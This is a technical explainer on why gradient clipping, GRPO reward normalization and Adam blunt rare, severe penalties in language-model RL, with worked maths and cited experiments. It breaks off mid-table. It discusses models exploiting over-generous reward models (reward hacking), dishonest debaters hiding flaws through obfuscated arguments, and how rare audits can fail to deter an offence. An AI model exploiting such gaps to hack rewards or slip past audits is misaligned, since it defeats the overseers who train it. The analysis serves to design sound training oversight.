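# How gradient clipping and Adam shrink the effect of rare, very large penalties in training

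## From a penalty to a change in the model's parameters

In reinforcement learning, a trainer scores a language model's outputs and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A penalty is a negative score for an output the trainer wants to discourage. The optimizer is the rule that converts each round of scores into a change in the parameters, and large training runs usually add protections against sudden jumps. Gradient norm clipping caps the size of the signal that enters the optimizer. Adam, a very widely used optimizer, scales each parameter's change relative to the size of its recent signals. Both keep training stable, but they also mean that a penalty of 1,000 may change the model hardly more than a penalty of 10. This matters to a trainer who hopes to deter a rare offence with infrequent, very large penalties.

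### How a score becomes an update

The usual method is the policy gradient. "Policy" is the field's word for the model in training. A gradient is a list with one number per parameter, and together the numbers give the direction in which to move the parameters so as to raise some quantity fastest. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the method at length; in outline, one round goes like this:

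1. The model writes outputs in response to a set of prompts, often several per prompt.
2. A human, a program or a second model gives each output a score, the reward.
3. The trainer subtracts a baseline from each reward, for instance the average reward of the other outputs to the same prompt. The remainder is the advantage. An output that scores 2 where the others average 5 has an advantage of −3.
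4. For each output, the software computes the gradient that would make that output more likely and multiplies it by the advantage. A positive advantage pushes the model towards the output and a negative one pushes it away, and twice the advantage pushes twice as hard.
5. The software averages these weighted gradients over the whole batch, the set of outputs that share one update.
6. The optimizer turns the average into a parameter update.

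The simplest optimizer is plain gradient descent (strictly ascent, since the aim is to raise the reward). It multiplies the average gradient by a small fixed number, the learning rate, and adds the result to the parameters. With θ for the parameters, α for the learning rate, B for the batch size, Aᵢ for the advantage of output i and sᵢ for the gradient of that output's log-probability, the update is

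θ ← θ + α · (1/B) · Σ Aᵢsᵢ

The baseline in step 3 makes the updates less noisy. It does not change the average update, as long as the baseline does not depend on the output being evaluated.

A popular variant, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), reuses each batch for several updates and stops using an output in those updates once its probability has moved far enough in the desired direction. Practitioners call this clipping too, but it acts on the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one. That ratio equals 1 at the first update on a batch, so PPO's clipping doesn't shrink any penalty in that update.

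### Why punish rarely and severely

Suppose an offence brings a gain b, auditors catch it with probability q, and the offender loses F when caught. F is the severity of the penalty, in the same units as the ordinary reward. The offence is worth b − qF on average, which is negative when F exceeds b/q. That threshold is 2b if auditors catch half of all offences and 10,000b if they catch one in 10,000.

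In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), the economist Becker built a theory of law enforcement on this kind of calculation. Catching offenders takes police, judges and juries, while a fine costs society almost nothing because the money only changes hands. If offenders respond only to the product of probability and punishment, the cheapest policy is to let the probability fall towards zero and raise the punishment to match. But people with experience in the courts commonly held that certainty deters more than severity, and the studies of seven American felonies that Becker cited mostly supported this. In his framework, this means that offenders like risk, so a small chance of a heavy sentence deters them less than the product of its probability and severity would suggest.

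The case for severity looks stronger for someone who trains a model than for a legislator. Audits take expert hours or computation, while raising F only requires changing a number in a configuration file. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the rule to training almost unchanged. In their model, a "solver" answers questions and an "auditor" checks some of the answers. The solver's deterrence margin is the audit probability multiplied by the gap between the reward for a good answer and the reward for a bad answer that the auditor catches, minus whatever the solver gains by misbehaving. They say a model has an incentive towards a behaviour when the training signal makes that behaviour more likely. Deterrence similarly means that training makes the offence less likely, whether or not the model reasons about punishment.

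Audit theory outside machine learning has the same tradeoff between the size of a penalty and the rate of audits. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models applicants who misreport their circumstances to obtain benefits or credit. In this model, the audit rate that holds the payoff from misreporting at a given level is inversely proportional to the penalty, so a penalty ten times as large requires only a tenth as many audits.

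A trainer would welcome that exchange in AI debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue over a question in short statements while a human judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. They hoped that a debater who said something false would face an opponent able to expose it. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, found that a dishonest debater can often escape exposure by building an argument so large that neither side knows where its few flawed steps are. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. The honest opponent can say only that each step has some small chance of being wrong, and a judge who inspects any one step will almost always find it sound. Checking every step would expose the flaw, but debate was supposed to make that unnecessary. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in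 *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, offer a partial remedy, a protocol under which an honest debater can beat such arguments with effort comparable to the opponent's. However, the protocol also rejects some correct arguments, those whose conclusion depends on small changes in the probabilities of their steps. A trainer who still worries about hidden flaws might therefore audit a few randomly chosen debates in full and attach an enormous penalty to any flaw found.

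### The assumption, and where it holds

This plan assumes that the effect of training depends only on the expected penalty, qF, so any q and F with the same product have the same effect.

For plain gradient descent with small steps, the assumption is correct. Take a toy policy with a single parameter θ that commits the offence with probability π = 1/(1 + e^−θ) and otherwise behaves honestly for a reward of 0. Its expected reward is π(b − qF), and the gradient of that reward is

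π(1 − π)(b − qF)

Detection and severity enter only as a product. On average, training lowers θ, and the offence rate with it, exactly when qF > b.

That statement is about averages, but a severe, rare penalty affects only a few updates, so it also helps to follow individual penalties. Under plain gradient descent, the total movement over a run is the sum of the separate updates. A penalty of size F adds −αFs/B to that sum, where s is the log-probability gradient of the penalized output. One penalty of 1,000 adds −1,000αs/B, the same total as a thousand penalties of 1 if s stays the same throughout.

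Small steps keep s nearly the same. The toy policy starts at θ = 0, where it offends half the time and s is 0.5. With batches of one output, no baseline and a learning rate of 0.0001, one penalty of 1,000 lowers θ by 0.05, and a thousand penalties of 1 lower it by 0.0506. The offence rate ends just under 49% either way. With a learning rate of 0.01, the single penalty cuts the offence rate to 0.7%, while the thousand small ones cut it to about 0.01%. The results differ because s grows as the offence becomes less likely, and the single update is calculated using only the starting value of s. The single penalty still has a huge effect, and plain gradient descent puts no limit on it.

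Evidence from actual language-model training supports the assumption less well. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested Becker's prediction on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The model learned from a less reliable reward model that gave too much reward for features such as formatting. Random audits replaced this score with a more reliable one and fined the model in proportion to any excess reward above a tolerance. Three versions kept the audit probability times the fine rate at 1. Two judge models then compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning.

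| Outputs audited | Fine per unit of overpayment above the tolerance | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

With 2% audits, severe fines produced almost no gain on this measure, although they halved the share of the reward gain that came from overpayment. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the variance of the training signal. The most negative advantage reached −28.7 with 2% audits and −7.5 with 20%, so a few fined outputs dominated each update in the severe version. Using 5% audits with no fine raised the win rate by only 1.4 points, which is evidence against the explanation that more audits help just by bringing more of the reliable score into training. Wang and colleagues did not vary the optimizer, so the experiment doesn't show how much clipping or Adam might have contributed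 to the severe version's smaller gain.

### Audit share and penalty rate

The audits in that experiment were also more frequent than they might seem. Each update averaged 512 outputs, eight for each of 64 prompts, so even the lowest audit share, 2%, meant about ten audits per update. The tolerance was set at the 90th percentile of overpayment before reinforcement learning, so at the start roughly one audit in ten would have led to a fine, or about one fine per update.

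A trainer has to track two frequencies. The share of transcripts audited determines q, the chance that an offence is penalized. The penalty rate, p, is the fraction of updates that contain a penalty, and the average gap between penalties is N = 1/p updates. Deterrence theory uses q, but the effect of clipping and Adam on a penalty depends on p, because they act once per update on the whole batch.

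Suppose a trainer audits 1 transcript in 10,000 and trains in batches of 512. The chance that a batch contains at least one audit is 1 − 0.9999^512, about 5%, or one update in 20. That is also the penalty rate if every transcript contains the offence and every audit finds it. Otherwise p is lower:

| Transcripts audited | Transcripts with the offence | Penalty rate p | Average gap N |
|---|---|---|---|
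| 1 in 50 | 10% | 64% | 1.6 updates |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 5% | 20 updates |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.5% | about 200 updates |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.05% | about 2,000 updates |

The first row approximates the start of the most severe version of the experiment by Wang and colleagues. In the other rows, a long run of ordinary updates separates one penalty from the next. A penalty spike is an update whose gradient comes almost entirely from a single very large penalty. Batch size also matters, since with 8,192 transcripts per batch, the same audit share would put an audit into 56% of updates. As training succeeds, p falls, because a model that offends a tenth as often receives about a tenth as many penalties, even with the same auditing effort and the same chance of catching any given offence.

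### The stages between the penalty and the parameters

In a real run, up to five stages can alter a penalty before it changes the model:

1. **Reward processing** turns the penalty into an advantage by subtracting a baseline and, in the method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, also dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, as *BNPO* (2025) describes.
2. **Batch averaging** combines the offending output's gradient with those of all the other outputs in the batch.
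3. **Norm clipping** measures the length of the combined gradient over all parameters, the global gradient norm, and scales the gradient down if that length exceeds a fixed threshold.
4. **Adam** divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by a measure of how large that parameter's gradients have recently been.
5. **Skip rules**, in runs that have them, discard the whole update when its loss or gradient norm is abnormally high.

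## Reward processing and batch averaging: what reaches the optimizer

Trainers usually rescale rewards before computing the gradient, so that one learning rate works for tasks with very different scores. This rescaling can remove all information about a penalty's size before norm clipping or Adam is applied.

### Clipped rewards in Atari agents

DQN (2015), a program that learned to play Atari games by estimating the future score from each action, clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1 because scores differ so much between games. A penalty of 1,000 would have become a penalty of 1. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues pointed out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) that such an agent learns to maximize how often it scores rather than its total score. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost is worth at least 100 points and a pellet 25, but after clipping the agent received a reward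 of 1 for either.

PopArt, a replacement for reward clipping, keeps running averages of the mean and variance of the values the network should predict, and uses them to rescale each new value. It also adjusts the network's last layer so that existing predictions don't jump when the scale changes. In Ms. Pac-Man, the PopArt agent hunted ghosts. Across 57 games, it did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32.

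PopArt restores the difference between large and small rewards when both occur regularly in the game. It still limits rare outliers, because the running averages include each new value before the network learns from it. If a new value has weight β in those averages, its rescaled size can't exceed √((1 − β)/β), which is about 100 for β = 0.0001. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested PopArt on outliers by training a small network to read binary numbers up to 1,023 and inserting 65,535 once every 1,000 examples. PopArt did best with β near 0.32, where the limit is about 1.5.

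### Group normalization

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the mean of a group's rewards and divides by their standard deviation, has a similar limit. Suppose that a group holds n outputs to the same prompt, of which n − 1 earn the reward r and one earns r − F:

1. The group mean is r − F/n.
2. The penalized output lies F(n − 1)/n below the mean, and each of the others lies F/n above it.
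3. The squared deviations add up to F²(n − 1)/n. Dividing by n − 1 and taking the square root gives the sample standard deviation, F/√n.
4. The penalized output's advantage is therefore

−[F(n − 1)/n] / [F/√n] = −(n − 1)/√n

If one of eight outputs is penalized and the other seven get equal rewards, the penalty size F cancels, and the penalized output's advantage is −2.47 whether the penalty is 1 or 1,000,000. The derivation in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) implies that a single wrong answer among seven right ones also gets −2.47, so training treats the most serious offence in such a group like an ordinary mistake. Software that uses the population standard deviation, which divides by n instead of n − 1, has a slightly different limit of −√(n − 1), or −2.65 for eight outputs. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in groups of two, the advantage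 depends only on the sign of the difference between the two rewards.

The limit is even lower if several outputs in a group receive the penalty. If four of eight outputs receive it and the other four have equal rewards, each penalized output has an advantage of −0.94. If all eight receive it, every advantage is zero and the penalty has no effect.

Real groups also contain ordinary differences in reward. Take eight outputs of which four earn 1 and four earn 0, and subtract a penalty F from one of the four that earned 1:

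| Severity F | Advantage of the penalized output | Gap between the other outputs that earned 1 and those that earned 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.94 | 1.87 |
| 1 | −0.72 | 1.93 |
| 10 | −2.45 | 0.30 |
| 100 | −2.47 | 0.028 |
| 1,000 | −2.47 | 0.0028 |

Raising F from 10 to 1,000 adds almost nothing to the deterrent, but it removes most of the group's remaining training signal about the task. At F = 1,000, the other seven outputs all have an advantage of about +0.35, whether they were right or wrong.

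The first and last rows also show that a larger penalty F cannot make up for too low a chance of detection. In this group, an unnoticed offence has an advantage of +0.94, and a caught one has −2.47 at worst. If auditors catch a share q of offences, the average advantage is 0.94(1 − q) − 2.47q, which is negative only when q exceeds about 27%, however large F is. Under the expected-penalty rule, catching one offence in 10,000 would have been enough with any F above 10,000.

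In *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) proved that both effects hold for any group with one extreme reward, and measured the second on real reward-model scores. They took 5,000 groups of 16 outputs and shifted one score at a time. A shift of 4 times the standard deviation of all the scores left 14.5% of the original contrast among the other outputs, and a shift of 16 times left 3.6%. Scores varied much less within a group than overall, so even the smaller shift removed most of the contrast. Their remedy limits each score's deviation before normalizing and keeps 52% of the contrast at the larger shift. It is designed to protect training from faulty scores, but it would limit a deliberate penalty in the same way.

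The same limit appears in training runs from *TRiMS* (Bian, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to reason more briefly. The maximum recorded advantage was 3.75, exactly the limit for groups of 16. It fell to 1.88 when the researchers divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. Reward dropped sharply near step 280 in the run with group normalization, but not in the other run. For a single penalty in a batch of 512 outputs, in groups of eight and with all other rewards equal, batch-wide division raises the limit from 2.47 to about 20, but F still cancels, so the advantage still doesn't reflect the penalty's severity. A huge penalty would also shrink ordinary differences across the whole batch, not just in its own group.

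*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) describes the opposite problem, in which normalization made a tiny reward large. Wang trained agents on simulated household tasks and added a small reward for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed at the task, this reward supplied most of the remaining variation, and normalization scaled it up to full size. The largest advantages stayed between 7 and 9 even when Wang changed the reward's coefficient tenfold, and success fell to about 0% or 1% in every case. Normalizing over one value per attempt would have limited advantages to 1.5, because Wang used groups of four attempts. The software instead pooled all the steps of the four attempts, up to 200 values, which raises the limit to about 14. The limit therefore depends on which values the software normalizes together.

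### Variants that let severity through

The simplest change, called Dr. GRPO, is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares it with the original GRPO. If one output in a group of n receives a penalty of F, its advantage is −F(n − 1)/n, which is −875 for a penalty of 1,000 in a group of eight. The other seven each receive +125, and ordinary differences between them keep their original size.

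When Wang removed only the division, the success rate recovered from about 0% to 51.6%, close to the 49.5% of agents trained without the extra reward. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, removed the division so that larger differences in quality would count for more. With division, the rewards 0, 0.5 and 1 get the same advantages as 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Their models improved faster and reached a higher peak reward without it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, left it out because it amplifies noise when rewards are finely graded.

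Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, found that dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards works like a step size that adapts to the prompt. It beat unnormalized training on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but there was no clear difference at 7 billion. These experiments suggest that dropping the division does little harm and sometimes helps. However, none of them involved a penalty hundreds of times the size of the ordinary reward, so they are weak evidence about whether training would stay stable with one.

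Another option is to replace the standard deviation with a measure that one outlier barely affects. To stop occasional high rewards from distorting small groups, *MC-GRPO* (2026) uses the median as the baseline and divides by the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from that median. For a lone penalty, though, the advantage grows in proportion to F. It can also become extremely large if more than half of the group earned the same reward, because the median absolute deviation is then zero and only a tiny constant remains in the denominator.

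A trainer can also normalize first and apply the penalty afterwards. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) compared the two orders on a driving model that had to stay within the drivable area in 99% of scenes. The method automatically raised the weight of this requirement while the model fell short. The version that mixed violations into the reward before normalizing missed the target even with the weight close to its maximum, because raising the weight also enlarged the standard deviation used to normalize the reward. The version that normalized violations separately and then applied the weight improved compliance within about 1,000 steps. In tests on real scenes, its compliance reached 92.8%, against 88.7% for the mixed version and 78.9% before reinforcement learning.

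In *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) subtract an extra penalty directly from the normalized advantage. They trained a controller for a hybrid vehicle that had to end each trip with its battery near a set charge. It sustained compliance in 75.4% of cases on average, against 27.4% for a version of PPO with the penalty in the reward. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to applying the penalty after normalization. But raising the weight of a penalty inside the reward from 100 to 1,000 did not steadily improve compliance, which is consistent with normalization canceling most of the increase.

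### Ratio clipping

PPO and GRPO then multiply each advantage A by the ratio ρ of the output's new probability to its old one, usually token by token. The clipped objective is

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" confines ρ to the range between the two limits and ε is often 0.2. For a penalized output A is negative, and the two sides of the range behave differently. Once ρ falls below 0.8, the objective becomes flat and the output stops contributing to the gradient. If ρ rises above 1.2, the minimum selects the unclipped term, ρA, which has no lower limit. With A = −2.47 and ρ = 10, the objective is −24.7 and the push against the output is ten times as strong as at ρ = 1. This is deliberate, since the model has moved the wrong way and should be free to move back. The ratio can rise because all outputs share the same parameters, so an update that favours one output may make a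 penalized one more likely as well.

Some trainers consider the open side dangerous and add a second limit, the "dual clip". Goel, Udathu and colleagues (2026) used it in *S3-R1* to train a model that searches for answers, following a 2020 proposal by Ye and colleagues. When the advantage A is negative, the dual clip stops the objective from falling below A times a constant greater than 1. If the constant is 3 and A is −2.47, the floor is −7.41. The objective is flat beyond that point and its gradient is zero, so a penalized output that has become more than three times as likely since the model wrote it adds no penalty to that update.

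Neither limit applies to A, so the first update on a batch uses an advantage of −875 in full. Severity can still lose some of its effect in later updates on the same batch. A harsh penalty may push ρ below 0.8 in one step and then have no effect on the remaining updates, while a mild penalty may continue to affect several of them.

### Averaging over the batch

The last step before the optimizer averages the gradients over all B outputs that share an update. If the penalty has not been normalized, one penalty of 1,000 in a batch of 512 changes the average by about 2 times (1,000/512) the log-probability gradient of the penalized output.

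Whether that contribution is large depends on the rest of the batch. Suppose the other outputs have advantages of about 1 and gradients of similar length. If the gradients all point the same way, their average has a length of about 1, and the penalty's contribution is twice as large. If they point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, so their average has a length of only about 1/√512, or 0.044, and the penalty's contribution is 44 times as large. The spike ratio, k, is the size of the spike's gradient divided by that of an ordinary gradient, so a penalty of 1,000 may produce a k between about 2 and 44. With group normalization, the penalty contributes at most 2.47/512, or 0.005, which is too small to cause a spike.

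B is the number of outputs per update, which can be much smaller than the number the model generates at a time. In their mathematics runs, Li, Tian and colleagues generated 3,072 outputs at a time and split them into eight updates of 384. A penalty on one output would appear in only one of the eight updates, where it would weigh eight times as much as in an average over all 3,072.

Averaging alone scales severe and mild penalties by the same factor. A batch 16 times as large gives each penalty a sixteenth of the weight but contains 16 times as many penalties on average, so the expected update under plain gradient descent stays the same. The larger batch does spread the penalties more evenly over the updates. This affects the later stages because clipping compares each gradient with a fixed threshold and Adam scales it relative to recent gradients.

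The most severe version of the audit experiment by Wang, Du and colleagues started with about one fine per update. At that rate, chance alone leaves more than a third of updates without a fine. The version with 20% audits produced about ten fines per update, so nearly every update contained several, and the number typically varied by about a third from one update to the next. Penalties this regular are part of the ordinary gradient, and the later stages damp them much less. Increasing the batch size can't easily make penalties from rare audits this regular. If auditors check 1 transcript in 10,000 and 10% of transcripts contain the offence, a batch would need a million transcripts to average ten penalties per update.

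## Gradient norm clipping: what is left of one huge penalty

Norm clipping matters most when reward processing preserves the size of a penalty, as in Dr. GRPO. Clipping limits how much such a penalty can change the model in one update, and the limit is the same for a penalty of 200 as for one of 1,000,000.

### The rule and its origin

Write g for the gradient of the whole batch, ‖g‖ for its length over all parameters together, and c for the clipping threshold. The optimizer then receives

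g · min(1, c/‖g‖)

If the gradient is shorter than c, the factor is 1 and nothing changes. If it is longer, clipping multiplies every entry by the same fraction, so the gradient keeps its direction and its length becomes c. Plain gradient descent then takes a step of length αc, regardless of F.

*Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich, 2023) traces the method to Mikolov's 2012 work on recurrent neural networks. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and apply the same weights at every step, so the gradient for an early item is multiplied by a similar factor for each later step. A factor of 1.1 over 100 steps makes the gradient nearly 14,000 times as long. That length is a poor guide to how far to move the parameters, so cutting it loses little. But the gradient from a penalty spike is long because the trainer chose a large F, so clipping removes what the trainer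 meant to add.

Because clipping scales the whole gradient, it also shrinks the contribution of every other output in the batch. Suppose the other outputs contribute a gradient of length 1, the penalty contributes one of length F at right angles to it, and c is 5:

| Severity F | Penalty's part after clipping | Ordinary part after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4.90 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 4.98 | 0.50 |
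| 200 | 5.00 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 5.00 | 0.005 |

Raising F from 10 to 1,000 strengthens the push against the offence by half a percent and removes almost everything the model would have learned from the other outputs in that update. When spikes are rare, this loss is small, and much smaller than the damage to the deterrent. At one spike per 100 updates, the model loses about 1% of its ordinary learning.

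### The break-even rate

Suppose the offence pays, so that an ordinary update pushes the model towards it with a gradient of +1. One update in 100 contains a penalty of F = 200, which produces a gradient of −200. Without clipping, the mean gradient is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01

and training reduces the offence. With c = 5, the spike shrinks to −5 and the mean becomes

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 5 = +0.94

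Training now favours the offence almost as strongly as it would with no penalties. Raising F to 2,000 or 2,000,000 leaves the second figure at +0.94.

Here are five combinations for which pF = 2, so the expected-penalty rule would treat them as equivalent:

| Penalty rate p | Severity F | Mean gradient, no clipping | Mean gradient, c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | −1.01 | +0.94 |
| 5% | 40 | −1.05 | +0.70 |
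| 10% | 20 | −1.10 | +0.40 |
| 20% | 10 | −1.20 | −0.20 |
| 40% | 5 | −1.40 | −1.40 |

Without clipping, all five deter the offence to a similar degree. With clipping, the sign changes somewhere between a penalty rate of 10% and one of 20%. To find the exact point, set the two pushes equal. Ordinary updates contribute (1 − p) × 1 and spikes contribute at most p × c, so penalties win only if

p > 1/(1 + c)

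For c = 5, this is one update in six. The formula does not contain F, so a more severe penalty cannot make up for a lower rate. If penalties occur once every N updates on average, the threshold c must exceed N − 1. A trainer who penalizes one update in 200 would need a threshold more than 199 times the length of an ordinary gradient, which would give hardly any protection against accidents.

In the earlier example of auditors who check 1 transcript in 10,000, the penalty rate is at most 5%. The mean gradient is then at least 0.95 − 0.25 = +0.70 for any F, so the offence grows until it reaches its maximum. More frequent audits could stop the growth sooner, but still at a high level. If the ordinary pull stays at +1, training increases the offence until penalties occur in one update in six. Without clipping, a penalty of 200 would hold them to one in 201, so clipping lets the offence settle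 at a rate more than 30 times as high.

These figures assume the worst case, in which the whole ordinary gradient pulls towards the offence. In a real batch, much of the gradient serves other things the model is learning. If only a fraction a of the ordinary gradient's length points towards the offence, and the spike points straight away from it, the break-even rate falls to a/(a + c). With c = 5, penalties outweigh the pull towards the offence if they occur in more than one in 51 updates when a = 0.1, or more than one in 501 when a = 0.01. A rare penalty can therefore still prevent the offence if the pull towards it is weak enough, but a larger F still makes no difference.

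### Why the error does not average out

Koloskova and colleagues showed that smaller steps or a longer run don't correct the bias that clipping introduces when training on random batches. When every gradient is exact, clipping only slows training down. Each step covers at most αc, so a model that starts far from the optimum needs more steps to reach it. With random batches, the gradients of individual batches still vary at the true optimum and cancel only on average. If the long gradients all point to one side, clipping shortens only those, so the gradients no longer cancel and the parameters settle at a different point.

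The example behind their proof has the same structure as a rare penalty. A single parameter x has the loss ½x² on most updates and ½(x + a)² on a fraction p of them. Most updates therefore pull x towards 0, and a few pull it towards −a. The average loss is lowest at x = −pa. With clipping, the frequent gradients near 0 pass unchanged while the rare ones shrink to c, and x comes to rest where (1 − p)x + pc = 0, which gives

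x = −pc/(1 − p)

For p = 0.01, a = 200 and c = 5, the true optimum is −2 and the clipped one is −0.05. If a rises to 1,000,000, the true optimum moves to −10,000 while the clipped one stays at −0.05.

For the general case, let σ² be the variance of the gradients around their mean and c the clipping threshold. Koloskova and colleagues proved that clipped training can always reduce the true gradient to about the smaller of σ and σ²/c, up to a constant factor, and that for some problems it can get no lower. For thresholds up to about 2σ, this bound is of the order of σ and raising c does not improve it. Above that, doubling c halves the bound. The bound does not depend on the learning rate or the number of updates. In their experiments on a simple quadratic function with skewed noise and on a small classification task, smaller steps improved the result without clipping but not with clipping.

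That is a worst-case bound. In the worked example above, σ is 20, while the mean gradient shifts by p(F − c) = 1.95. For a penalty with a known maximum, the shift disappears once c exceeds the length of the spike, as Koloskova and colleagues note for their own example, but then clipping no longer affects the penalty. Earlier proofs avoided the bias by assuming that the noise is symmetric, bounded below the threshold, or averaged away by very large batches. An audit scheme that only punishes violates the first assumption by design, and a huge F violates the second.

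Suvorikova, Gladin and colleagues (2026), in *Clipped or Unclipped?*, likewise proved that a fixed threshold can shift the point where training settles if the noise is asymmetric. They also measured the effect on records from an online shop's recommendation system. The task was to use records from a policy that strongly favoured some items to predict clicks under a policy that shows 80 items at random. To correct for the difference, records of items the old policy rarely showed get higher weights. The largest weight was 12,500, so a few records produced very large gradients, which carried information the predictor needed.

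The researchers chose a clipping threshold of 5 on separate runs and kept it fixed. They compared the 95th-percentile error across runs with and without clipping:

| Training length | Error with clipping, relative to no clipping |
|---|---|
| the length used to choose the threshold | 0.63 |
| 4.2 million records | 0.79 |
| 33.6 million records | 1.89 |

Clipping helped early in the run, when a single extreme record could make the predictor inaccurate. Over time, random errors averaged out, but clipping had also shifted where the predictor settled, and that shift remained. The clipped version therefore ended with nearly twice the error of the unclipped one. The best threshold also depended on the length of the run. At 4.2 million records, a threshold of 10 gave a lower error than 5, and much tighter clipping gave a far higher error than no clipping.

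### The case for clipping

The same work gives the main argument for clipping. Suppose gradients have finite variance but heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. Training without clipping may do well on average but occasionally fail badly, because one extreme gradient can dominate everything the model has learned. If a trainer wants the chance of failure to be at most δ, the guaranteed upper bound on the error grows in proportion to 1/√δ without clipping, but only in proportion to √log(4/δ) with a well-chosen threshold. For a failure chance of 1 in 10,000, these factors are 100 and about 3.3, ignoring constants.

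When the tails are somewhat lighter and the run is long, clipping helps less. Suvorikova and colleagues found that the leading error is then the same with or without clipping, and that clipping improves only a smaller term. Their best guarantees also come from thresholds that grow with the length of the run, whereas a fixed threshold eventually reduces accuracy. Still, anyone who pays for a single large training run has good reason to prefer the clipped version, because it rarely fails.

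There is also a geometric reason to limit the step, even when the penalty is fully intended. A gradient describes the slope at the current parameters, so it is a good guide only over a short distance. Multiplying a penalty by 100 multiplies both the slope and the curvature of the penalized term by 100, so the distance over which the gradient is reliable stays the same while the unclipped step becomes 100 times as long. However, clipping discards the excess instead of spreading it over the following updates.

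So the disagreement is mostly about what a rare, large gradient represents. The statistical results treat it as noise around a signal that the ordinary gradients also contain. But when a trainer audits rarely, only the large gradients contain any signal against the offence.

### Long gradients in reinforcement learning

In practice, long gradients often come from bad scores. Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021), in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, studied PPO on eight simulated robot-control tasks. They first looked at updates where the model was still the version that produced the data. These gradients had heavy tails, which grew heavier as training went on. Dividing each gradient by its advantage removed the heavy tails, so the advantages were responsible. The heavy tails came mostly from negative advantages, while positive ones stayed well behaved.

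In later updates on the same batch, the ratios of new to old probabilities were a second source of extreme values. PPO implementations usually clip the ratio, the loss of the value network (which predicts future reward) and the gradient norm. Garg and colleagues found that this clipping largely offset the heavy tails that came from the ratios but did not change those in the advantages.

The researchers then capped the negative advantages directly, with a limit tuned for each task, and performance improved on five of the eight tasks. This is evidence that extreme negative scores can hurt training, but it only partly applies to deliberate penalties. The extreme values in these tasks seem to have come largely from a value network that overestimated the returns from bad actions, so capping them removed errors, whereas capping a correct penalty would remove accurate information.

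They also tried replacing all three kinds of clipping with a robust average. This method splits the batch into blocks, averages the gradient within each block, and takes the geometric median of those averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. On seven of the eight tasks, it performed close to standard PPO. A single penalty would affect only one block, and one distant block has little effect on the median, so this method would probably suppress it even more than norm clipping does.

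Norm clipping limits the length of the first update on a batch, which ratio clipping does not. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, point out that one large first gradient can move the model far from its starting point, and ratio clipping cannot bring it back.

Clipping the gradient norm may not be enough, however. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train language models on mathematics, adjusting only a handful of parameters, each of which affected every layer. They clipped the gradient norm at 1 and passed the result to a version of Adam. In a few runs, the norm before clipping jumped to between 100 and 10¹¹, after which the reward collapsed and never recovered. One model's training reward fell from 0.59 to 0.01, and another's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 82% to 40%.

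The cause was rounding error. The software computed the tokens' old probabilities in a separate low-precision pass, so for unlikely tokens the ratio of new to old probability could be far from 1 when it should have been exactly 1. Ratio clipping doesn't limit large ratios for tokens with a negative advantage, so a single faulty token could dominate the gradient of the whole batch. Norm clipping then shortened the gradient but left it pointing in that token's direction. A dual clip, the floor on the objective described earlier, stopped single tokens from dominating the gradient and kept its norm below 5 in these runs.

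The failures were rare. Kulkarni and colleagues saw none with LoRA, a common method that trains many more parameters, and none in models already tuned to follow instructions. But the failures show that a gradient spike can do harm even after clipping shortens it. The same is true of a deliberate penalty. If the gradient from one penalized transcript pushes the model away from something useful as well as from the offence, clipping leaves both effects in the update, in the same proportion.

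### Thresholds in use

The worked examples give the clipping threshold as c, a multiple of the length of an ordinary gradient, but training software takes an absolute threshold. Kulkarni and colleagues set it to 1, as did Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*. A threshold of 1 corresponds to c = 5 if ordinary gradients in the run have a length of 0.2. If their length is 1, c is 1 and the break-even rate rises to one update in two.

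Zhao and colleagues recorded how often the threshold took effect. They used distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token in the student's own answers. There were no penalties, so the counts describe ordinary gradients:

| Student and task | Teacher | Updates clipped, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
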